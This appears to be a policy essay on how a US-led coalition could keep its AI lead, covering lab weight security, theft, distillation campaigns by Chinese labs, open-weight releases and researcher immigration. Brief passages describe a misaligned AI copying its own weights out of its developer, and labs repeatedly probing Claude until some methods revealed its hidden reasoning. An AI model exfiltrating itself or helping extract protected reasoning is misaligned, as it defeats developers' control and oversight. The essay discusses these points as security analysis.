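In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. If both are right, the two companies have moved by less than one level in a year and a half.

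Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the newspaper relied on two unnamed people and that Reuters could not confirm the story. But neither company disputed the rating in the replies reported by ProtoThema. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said that security was among its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that experts called for stronger safeguards and more government oversight.

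The rating is also consistent with Anthropic's aim. Its safeguards policy includes a security standard, ASL-3, which is meant to protect its models against most attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of those attackers: criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The list leaves out a state that singles out Anthropic and invents a new method of attack, which is the attacker that matters most for the strategy. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI dramatically accelerated research. The paper gave Anthropic 10% on whether it sets measurable security thresholds, because its policy described roughly how much effort to spend instead of what result to reach.

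Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version keeps ASL-3 for all models and adds protection against insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry include RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't committed to following these recommendations itself.

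Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's abilities, and reserves SL4 for roughly when AI does AI research with almost no human involvement. ailabwatch, a newsletter critical of AI companies, objects that these are only recommendations and found no details that would make them credible.

Average security across companies can be misleading, because a thief needs only one model near the frontier. If three companies have models of similar strength and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

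### Known thefts and leaks

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the same report. This is only mildly reassuring, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security officials told RAND that the public never learns of the vast majority of top-level state attacks.

RAND, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA fits this description, since copies spread online in 2023 soon after Meta shared the model with approved researchers.

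The best-documented thefts involve research and design secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from a staff forum, but had not reached the systems that held its models. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Thefts through an employee and a messaging system are consistent with RAND's view that methods are harder to guard than weights.

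A misaligned AI might also copy its own weights out of the company. The SL5 draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists weight security among the barriers that would keep its own models from doing harm. Security therefore helps protect against loss of control even if no foreign government ever tries to break in.

### A stolen twelve months against a guarded six

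Suppose one coalition leads by 12 months but its rival steals its newest model once a year, while another leads by only six months but nobody can steal from it.

The day after a theft, the first coalition's lead is zero because both sides have the same best model. The lead then grows by a month each month as the coalition builds better models. After a year, the rival's own research would have caught up with the stolen model anyway, and the thieves steal again. The lead averages six months over the year, the same as the second coalition's constant lead.

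Security matters more the better the other tools work, because theft takes more from a longer lead. For any lead of L months up to 12, one theft a year reduces the average to L − L²/24. A seven-month lead, about what the United States has now, would average five months, and any lead of 12 months or more would average six. So if better chip controls and a crackdown on copying produced the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, an annual theft would take away nearly all of the improvement.

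The averages also make the first coalition's position look better than it is. If it suddenly needed to stop for four months to make a model safe, it would have enough lead in only eight months of the twelve, and it might not know which eight, whereas the second coalition could always stop for that long. If the safety work needed nine months, the first coalition would have enough lead a quarter of the time, and the second never would. The guarded lead is therefore better for a short pause, but a long pause is only ever possible with the larger lead.

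An undetected theft is the worst outcome, because the cautious coalition might pause for nine months, believing it was a year ahead, while its rival had already caught up and kept working. A coalition that wants to regain a lead lost to theft also has to race, because it can recover the lead only by continuing to build.

These calculations assume that the thief gets the newest internal model and can use it immediately. A rival short of chips would gain less, while one that used the stolen model for AI research might gain much more.

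### What security costs

Security measures at SL4 and above interfere with daily work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods to interfere more than protecting weights, because protecting what people know can mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people.

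If strict security slowed research by a tenth, the coalition would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year. With a seven-month lead, a theft would take away about two months of that lead on average, so the precautions would save more time than they lost that year only if the chance of a theft were above about 60%. With a 12-month lead, a theft would take away six months, and a 20% chance would be enough. Nobody has measured the real slowdown, and lost months are only part of the harm from a stolen model, since terrorists or a hostile army could use it without safeguards. But these figures may help explain why companies haven't hurried to tighten security. A company bears the whole burden of its own security, while much of the benefit goes to the public. ProtoThema notes that tighter security could slow companies that are competing to build stronger models.

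Even for someone who wants AI to go more slowly, the delay would be a poor substitute for pacing, because researchers aren't working on safety while they wait for permission.

Secrecy makes outside safety work harder. The SL5 draft places interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, in the same enclaves as the weights, where only tested and approved code may run. Outsiders already depend on the companies' goodwill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wants evaluators to see companies'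 internal systems. A spy could bribe an evaluator, but a dozen carefully vetted evaluators add little to the risk from thousands of employees.

Keeping methods secret has another drawback, because some of them also make AI safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If someone had stolen this technique before its inventors published it, the thief could have made all its later models more useful and better behaved. Every other company's models would have behaved worse for longer if the inventors had kept it secret.

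Strict security can also concentrate power. If 20 people control the only copies of the strongest model, and their colleagues know only their own part of the work, a few executives or officials could use the model for their own ends with little chance of being noticed. This risk depends heavily on how the security is designed. Requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation, with no exception for the chief executive, protects against coups as well as spies. RAND thinks that reaching SL5 will probably take help from the national security community, which would move some of the power to the state.

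### Does security calm the race?

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make racing worse. A coalition whose models keep getting stolen would have to keep racing to have any lead. If rivals cannot steal the models, they have to fund their own research, and the leader can use some of its lead to be more cautious without wondering whether it is still ahead.

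The opposite effect is also plausible. A government that can't see into its rival's laboratories may assume the worst. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built more of its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful. Beijing might react the same way to a fenced site where American companies run models that nobody outside has seen. If China could no longer steal American secrets, it might also spend far more on its own programme.

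This objection applies more to secrecy about a model's abilities than to security for its weights. A company can protect the weights and still publish what the model can do, how it tested the model and what went wrong. Secrecy about methods is harder to combine with openness, because a detailed account of a model's abilities often hints at how its makers achieved them.

An agreement between rivals may even depend on good security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors who wanted to monitor how a country uses a powerful model would have to monitor every copy. That is practical only if the weights stay in a few known places and the other side can check that they do. The owners would then have to let a rival's inspectors, some of whom would probably be spies, close enough to the weights to confirm that nobody had copied them.

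## Copying by distillation and release of open weights

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights perfectly secure, a rival can copy much of what the model can do by collecting enough of the answers the developer sells and training its own model on them. IFP estimates that Chinese labs recover about six and a half months of the American lead this way.

### From questions to a better model

In distillation, a weaker model, called the student, is trained on the replies of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher huge numbers of questions on the skills it wants the student to learn, such as repairing software. It discards the bad replies and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's replies more probable, by reducing the sum of −ln p over all the words of a reply, where p is the probability that the student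 gave to each word. A word with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most where the teacher used words that the student was unlikely to produce.

Distillers want the teacher's reasoning more than its final answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which the student learns almost nothing about the next problem, while the reasoning may run to thousands of words. The teacher can also mark the student's work, so a lab can let the student attempt a problem many times and reinforce the attempts with the best marks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme.

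A student model trained by distillation can, in principle, surpass its teacher if it then practises on problems with checkable answers. Imitation alone pulls the student towards the teacher's level. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That is roughly true if they rely on imitation alone.

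Distillation transfers skills better than facts. A few million answers can show a student model how to break a problem into steps, but they cover only a small part of what a large model knows. This fits Epoch AI's finding that distillation saved far more compute on a mathematics test than on a science test. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on abuse of its models, that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with nearly every task.

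Safeguards transfer badly to a distilled model. The original company's filters run on its own servers and are not copied, and a training set of answers about coding contains few examples of the original model refusing to help with a weapon.

Distillation is not inherently theft. American labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics train small models on the answers of larger ones. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that the owner of the teacher model hasn't authorised. The term also excludes the advantages any follower gets from cheaper data and proven methods.

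According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and to work on the design of its models. This help is hard to classify as distillation, because Alibaba was using Claude as a research assistant and would have benefited even if none of the answers had gone into a training set. As AI does more AI research, this kind of access could matter more than distillation.

### What the disclosures contain

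In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security recounts. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

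In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September the count for Alibaba had reached 151 million. The table gives Anthropic's September totals and the daily averages calculated from them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
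|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was much smaller than Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half as high. At that rate, DeepSeek would have generated everything Anthropic attributed to it in February in about four hours. Some of the growth may come from better detection.

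These traffic counts don't show how much any model improved. Some of the traffic had other purposes, such as Alibaba's research and Zhipu's sorting of its training data. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely. The counts also come from a company that competes with the labs it accuses.

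Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as the work of their own models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in ten days. One came from a user who probably worked with the Chinese military and thought he was giving surveillance footage to Moonshot's Kimi. This also casts some doubt on estimates of the lead, because a tester who reached a Chinese model through its maker's online service might have been testing Claude. Results from downloaded weights are more reliable.

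On 8 September American security agencies made the accusation official. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The published evidence is weaker than that conclusion. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both went on sale later. They also put the total at "billions of tokens" (words and parts of words), whereas the first stage of training a large model uses trillions. Distillation could still be central to the later stages, where a lab teaches the model to reason and use tools, and Klein also places the gains there.

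The dispute over Kimi K3 was harder to settle. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, had found K3 identifying itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but K3 could also have picked up the habit from the large amount of Claude's writing on the internet. According to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers complained that the White House had shown no evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own innovations. The public got access to Fable 5 only about six weeks before K3 came out, which is long enough to refine a model on new answers but hardly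 long enough to build one of K3's size. Copying from Fable can therefore explain at most the final stage of K3's training.

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published its story in February, and in September DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer the AP. China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a common practice that American developers also use on Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. The foreign ministry responded to Anthropic's accusations by saying that Beijing firmly opposes smears and distortions of fact, according to Now財經's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈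 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. In these replies, the ministries did not address the accusation about fake accounts, which is the part that calling distillation a common practice does least to answer.

### Hiding the reasoning, and other defences

Companies try to withhold a model's reasoning because distillers want it most. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, but has not published how large the effect is. Labs have found ways to make the model reveal the hidden text, and Anthropic has responded with further restrictions. One lab tried over 12,000 requests to see which would work. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the lab then used the few successful methods in a larger campaign. A high rejection rate is therefore little assurance of security, because an attacker can keep reusing a single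 method that works.

A stronger result comes from one narrow field, hacking. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems, but Anthropic's safeguards degraded the answers so badly that Zhipu gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but a lagging company can still learn from whichever strong model is least protected.

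Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Keeping a model off the market is probably the best defence, though the developer gives up most of the revenue. Delaying release also helps, because rivals can't start copying a model's answers until they have access to them.

Companies also look for suspicious accounts. Distillers buy access through resellers who disguise the real customer and spread the work over thousands of accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies advise companies to check customers' identities, watch for accounts that are active around the clock, and quietly give suspicious accounts shallower answers or a weaker model. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 exchanges a day per account, which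 a busy programmer using automated tools might also reach.

Secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers would also harm honest customers. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 distillers and 990 honest customers, so more than half of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers, who would have no way to find out. A safety researcher who was wrongly flagged might publish results that don't apply to the model the public uses.

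### The memo, the bill and the objections

The White House science office's memo NSTM-4 treats foreign distillation as a threat to national security. According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the office considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate against copying on this scale. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, cleared the Foreign Affairs Committee without objection. The draft described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and to consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or imposing financial sanctions. Sanctions would hurt companies such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has been gaining American users.

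Critics object that the bill relies too heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and change often, so a firm could widen the scope of a federal penalty by changing its terms. 何 reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence against each company the government names, and to protect open-source developers and safety researchers explicitly. These changes seem sensible and would weaken the bill little, since the campaigns Anthropic describes involve large-scale fraud.

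The agencies' list shows the danger of defining distillation attacks loosely. They accuse Moonshot of distilling several models, including GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gave away under a licence that lets people build on it. A bill introduced in October would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

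Other critics think AI companies are poorly placed to complain. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. One claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, Music Business Worldwide reports, and Anthropic defends the copying as fair use. Anthropic's own complaint is legally different, since it is mainly about fake accounts and broken contracts, but the cases are similar enough to lose the companies sympathy. The similarity does not affect whether distillation shortens the lead. A government could reasonably decide that Anthropic deserves no special protection and still want to stop distillation.

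Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* quotes its technology editor's view that governments can't stop software at the border and should strengthen their own defences instead. This goes too far for distillation, because every copied answer comes from an American company's servers, and the company can refuse to send it. The argument is much stronger for a finished model that anyone can download.

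### What a lead protects when weights are free

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, it promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), Kimi K3 was the largest open language model to date. The Insider reports that it trailed only the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks, at a fraction of the price. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its developer can't monitor the copies or take them back.

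Running K3 is harder than downloading it. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so holding it in memory alone requires 35 H100 chips. A company, a university or a well-financed criminal group could rent that many, but most individuals could not. But anyone with the weights can also train a smaller model on K3's outputs, and the developer cannot ban their account or hide the model's reasoning from them.

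Chip controls can't stop the release of open weights from making a lead temporary. Terrorists and criminals can get each dangerous ability once an open model has it, so the value of a lead against misuse depends on what defenders can do in the months before that. Since April, Project Glasswing has let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their software. If Tang Jie is right that a Chinese model will match it by the end of December, and its maker publishes the weights, those defenders will have had nearly nine months. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, though many organisations install repairs late or never. It is probably too short for biology, where new vaccines and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA can take years.

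Distillation and open weights each increase the risk from the other. If IFP's estimate is right, ending distillation would roughly double the time defenders have before an equally capable model is free to download. That extra time seems a better argument for anti-distillation measures than the companies' lost revenue, and it would matter even if countries weren't racing to lead in AI.

A lead protects more against the other dangers. Loss of control is most likely to begin with the newest and most capable systems, which the leader builds first and can test before anyone else can match them. People who get a model's weights, whether released or stolen, also don't get the chips needed to run millions of copies. Over time, though, many people will be running slightly older systems carelessly, even if the leader is careful with its own.

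Open weights benefit researchers, who can examine the inside of a model without its maker's permission, and poorer countries, which can use it without depending on a few American companies. China's commerce ministry likewise presents distillation as a way to spread AI's benefits.

American open models can shorten the coalition's lead. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead in closed models, and an American company publishes the weights of a model that matches the best closed models of nine months earlier. China can download it the same day, which cuts its lag to nine months. Keeping a lead as long as Anthropic hopes for would therefore require American developers to hold back open releases as well as defeat copying. Chinese developers currently make the strongest open models, so such a limit would sacrifice little today, but Anthropic does not ask policymakers for one.

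## Immigration policy and the supply of AI researchers

A rival can learn an American lab's methods by hiring the people who developed them. Supporters of the strategy therefore want governments to compete for researchers as well as chips. When a researcher moves from a Beijing lab to San Francisco, the difference between the number of American and Chinese researchers changes by two, because the United States gains one and China loses one. Recruiting someone who would otherwise have worked in Toronto changes it by one.

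A coalition that wants time for safety work benefits more from a rival losing a researcher than from gaining one itself. The loss slows the rival, while the gain speeds up frontier AI and brings dangerous systems closer, unless the newcomer works on safety. In principle, the United States could recruit Chinese researchers and give them only non-sensitive work. China would still lose them, even though they would add little to American AI.

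Governments can attract people from abroad, keep those who have already trained in the country, or restrict what foreigners may work on. The main American restriction is the deemed export rule, which treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreigner as an export to that person's country. A firm that needs a license to send a chip design to Shanghai also needs one to show it to a Chinese citizen in California. The rule uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and exempts refugees, American permanent residents and research meant for publication. It applies only to listed technology, which includes know-how for making advanced chips but few of the methods that AI labs use to train models.

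### What the 89% fall measures

The most quoted figure on talent comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which reports that 89% fewer AI specialists are moving to the United States than in 2017, and 80% fewer than a year earlier. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) repeats the claim almost unchanged.

The underlying chart shows the net flow of people to the United States, which is arrivals minus departures, as an average of twelve monthly figures. The average peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025, so the annual net gain fell from nearly 3,900 people to 312. A gain of 312 could mean 400 arrivals and 88 departures, or 5,000 arrivals and 4,688 departures. The obvious remedy would be easing visas in the first case and giving people better reasons to stay in the second.

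The chart also leaves out China. Zeki, the company that supplied the data, identifies talent only outside China, and the chart covers 21 countries. Their gains and losses in 2025 add up to a net gain of four people, as one would expect if the data recorded only moves among them. Even a large number of researchers moving from the United States to China would hardly show up. India lost the most people on this measure, about 200, and Canada lost 85.

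The fall is steep, and it probably means that the United States has become less attractive to researchers from friendly countries. But Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the country, and even the peak year added less than 2% to that number. A few bad years would slow the growth of that workforce without shrinking it much.

### Where top researchers train and work

Better evidence about China comes from NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, recorded where a sample of the conference's 2019 and 2022 authors took their first degrees and where they worked. The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers from 2025, with almost 4,000 authors. Both studies used the country of the first degree as a proxy for nationality.

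| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The American share fell from 59% in 2019 to 32% in 2025, but NeurIPS grew from 1,428 accepted papers to more than 5,000, so the smaller share represents about twice as much research. Acceptance at a conference that size is also a looser measure of who is elite. The Economist adds that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works for companies that keep their results secret. The table therefore probably overstates China's position at the frontier.

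American AI depends heavily on people from China. In 2025, about 35% of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, as many as had one from the United States. Of the 483 people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, 15% had a degree from a Chinese university, although that list included marketing and design staff.

The last row of the table matters most for the strategy. About two thirds of the Chinese graduates good enough for NeurIPS worked outside China in 2019, but only a third did by 2025.

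### Who stays

Most Chinese researchers who do come to the United States stay. CSET found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates at American universities were still in the country five years later. *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025), from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives a more recent government estimate for all science and engineering. Of 15,800 Chinese citizens who earned doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 83% lived in the United States in 2023, compared with 73% of all foreign graduates and 50% of South Koreans.

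Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could easily be seven points higher or lower.

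A head count also gives all ten returnees equal weight. One of them was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. If a few people account for most of the progress in a field, a country that keeps 87% of its researchers can still lose one of those few people.

The Economist's figures look worse for America. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The two results can both be right because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people already working in America in 2019, while The Economist counted whoever published in 2025, including those who had studied in Britain or Singapore. The Economist's count would leave out someone who joined OpenAI and stopped publishing but include a returnee who kept publishing at a Chinese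 university.

None of these rates covers students who never came. Chinese enrolment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to Simon (2026), *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, which favours a less confrontational foreign policy. His breakdown by subject implies about 266,000 in 2024–25. The official data also end before President Trump's second term began in January 2025, so they don't show the effect of recent policy. Among all foreigners finishing research doctorates, the share who intended to stay rose from 72% in 2018 to about 76% in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*.

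### DeepSeek's authors

The study that worried Washington most, Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), used OpenAlex, a public database of academic publications, to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Forty-nine had some American affiliation, and most of those had returned to China. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) extended the list to 356 authors and seven papers and found that a similar share, 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers in China.

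The finding about home-grown researchers is fairly solid. The Economist similarly reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. The finding about returnees is much weaker. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains people and then fails to keep them, but they looked only at people who worked for a Chinese company. A Chinese graduate who stayed in California to work for Google wouldn't be an author of a DeepSeek paper, so their method could hardly have found the people America kept. The government's 83% is a far better estimate of how many stay.

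The data have other problems. The credits include dozens of people who labelled data and others from the business and compliance teams. The American affiliations include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies, which suggests that OpenAlex sometimes merged people with the same name. Zegart and Johnston list Wenfeng Liang among the researchers who moved back and forth between the two countries, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied in Hangzhou and made his career there. Merged records would exaggerate the number of DeepSeek staff with American experience, so the company may be even more home-grown than the study found.

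### Visas

The main American visa for skilled workers is the H-1B. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and demand usually exceeds supply. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, for which employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to Financial Express' *Relief for H-1B applicants*.

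*Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?*, in Financial Express, reports that the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, counted only about 85 employers that had paid the fee by February 2026. That understates normal demand, because employers file most petitions in spring. The fee was also poorly targeted for AI policy, because a frontier lab can afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants, while a university or a young company often can't. It applied to people abroad, so it did little to push out Chinese doctoral students already in America but made it harder to recruit researchers from Bangalore or Beijing.

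Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is legal. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025. On 8 June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that only Congress could impose, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to restore it while the government appealed (*$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, The National Law Review, 2026). Trump's order was due to expire after a year unless he extended it (*Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee*, The National Law Review, 2026). Even if the fee ends, a researcher choosing between job offers in two countries has to consider what the next order might do.

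The fee's defenders argue that companies use the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper foreigners. Senator Tim Sheehy, who introduced the End H-1B Abuse Act in July, says the bill would also put national security first. AI companies have an interest in admitting more researchers, since they save money when more people compete for their jobs. The complaint about cheap labour has some merit for routine programming but very little for the few thousand people who could help build a frontier model.

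Several groups have proposed quicker immigration routes for AI researchers. IFP made attracting "superstar AI talent" one of the six priorities it sent the White House in 2025. ITIF, a Washington think tank, recommends concentrating on Chinese, Indian and South Korean doctoral graduates already in America in *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025). Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI told officials to speed up visas for AI specialists, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Researchers with a strong record can still apply for the O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit.

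Other governments took the opportunity to recruit researchers. In 2025 the European Commission offered €500 million to bring them to Europe, Britain set up a £54 million fund, and Canada budgeted C$1.7 billion to recruit more than a thousand. These programmes cover all the sciences, and most began too late to affect Stanford HAI's figures for 2025. In those figures, Britain gained about 60 AI people, more than any country except the United States. A researcher who moves from Boston to London still works within the coalition, although the United States loses them.

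China introduced a K visa in October 2025, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. ITIF expects American policy to push Indian and South Korean graduates toward it. Few such graduates seem to have reached China's frontier labs so far. Of the 201 DeepSeek authors, 197 had studied or worked in China. China's efforts to bring back its own graduates probably matter more. Its Qiming Plan offers them salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Chinese officials also reportedly told some leading AI researchers in 2025 to avoid visiting the United States.

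### Openness against security

A country that recruits foreign scientists can let in spies, or can drive useful people to a rival by treating them with suspicion. The United States made both mistakes within a few years. European refugees helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and one of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave its design to the Soviet Union. In 1950 American officials accused Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

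Insider theft is a real risk, as the conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding showed. Nationality is also relevant, because Chinese officials can put pressure on an engineer's parents in China but can't pressure most Americans this way. The question is how much harm a general policy of suspicion does.

Scrutiny of researchers with ties to China has already done harm. Under the China Initiative, which began in 2018, the Justice Department prosecuted a number of these researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them, Sheehan and Zhuang report. Last year Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its links with China. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese government research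 institute RIETI, cites a 2025 *Nature* poll in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers said they were considering leaving the United States. Unhappy people are more likely to answer such a poll, and many who consider leaving never do, so the 87 researchers who stayed are better evidence than the poll.

The harshest policy would be for American labs to dismiss everyone with a Chinese first degree, about 35% of their researchers by the NeurIPS measure. For a rough calculation, suppose a lab's speed is proportional to people^0.3 × compute^0.7. The labs would then work about 12% more slowly and lose a month and a half of progress each year. One theft of the newest model a year takes about two months off a seven-month lead, on average. The dismissals would therefore be worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about 70 percentage points, or by more if the dismissed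 researchers went to work for Chinese employers. If people matter less, with an exponent of 0.1, the required cut falls to about 25 points, which is still more than one could expect from a measure that does nothing about hackers or Americans who take bribes.

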